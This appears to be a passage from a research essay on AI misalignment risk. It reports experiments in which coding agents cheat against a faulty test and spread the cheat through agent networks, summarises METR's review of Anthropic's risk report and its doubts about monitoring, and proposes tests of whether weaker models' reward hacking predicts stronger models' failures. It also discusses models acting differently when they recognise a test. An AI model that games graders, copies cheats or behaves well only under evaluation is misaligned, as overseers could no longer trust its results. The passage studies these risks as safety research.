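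Rejecting cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, but even a rejected one gives them working code that passes the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating grew by about 40% a round, from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share rose gradually, even though each agent either cheated or didn't.

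Contagion matters because it makes agents fail together. Suppose each of 20 agents has a 5% chance of cheating. If they act independently, the chance that all 20 cheat is about one in 10^26. If they all copy the same agent, it is 5%. The average rate of cheating is 5% in both cases, but a safeguard that relies on agents checking one another's work would fail far more often when they copy.

Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. In the networks, they held it to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record had labeled a cheat as accepted, warnings worked much less well, and 82% of agents still cheated after one warning. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

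None of these models was trained during the experiments, so the jump from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 required no further optimization of its parameters. Stopping training earlier would not by itself prevent such a jump, because the jump depends on what the agent sees after deployment. The harm was small (bad code for a faulty test), so the experiments are evidence of abrupt switches but not of extreme outcomes.

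### A finding of low risk

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the chance that misalignment would lead to a catastrophe. METR assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

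They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

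If risk is low because models can't yet do much damage, the low estimate doesn't favor either view, since both expect weak systems to cause little harm. It is also limited evidence that developers' repairs will keep working, because the repairs weren't the main reason for it. The softening view would be better supported by evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe but reliably doesn't.

The reassurance may not last long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale." *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research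 was low for the models of July 2026, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Forecasting the next model's failures

Researchers could distinguish between the views by testing whether failures in weaker models predict those in stronger ones. They would run models of increasing capability in a closed environment that contains something worth protecting, such as customer data in a simulated company, and score them all with the same grader, which would have known flaws. The tasks would need to be too hard for any of the models to complete honestly, since a stronger model that could complete them might cheat less simply because it had less need to.

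Before testing each new model, the researchers would publish a forecast, based on earlier models, of how often it will cheat, which strategies it will use and how much damage its worst runs will do. After each test, they would patch the exploits they had found and check whether the patches held against the next model.

If the softening view is right, the forecasts will be roughly accurate and the repairs will mostly hold. If the confirmation view is right, stronger models will find strategies that the forecasts missed and that cause larger losses, and repairs that worked on one model will fail on a later one. A change of strategy with similar losses would be weaker evidence for the confirmation view, because it would not show that greater capability leads to extremes. If the worst damage came from models that ignored the grader and pursued something else, that would favor the view that the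 curves concern a different problem. Tests of reward-seeking could help identify such cases.

The researchers would have to record every run, and they would need many runs. By the rule of 3/n, after 43 runs without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 disaster-free runs for each model.

Models might also behave differently if they recognize the test, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own models may do so more often than it believes. The researchers could check for this by varying how realistic the environment is. If stronger models behaved well only in the versions they could easily recognize as tests, their good results would be weak evidence of how they act elsewhere.
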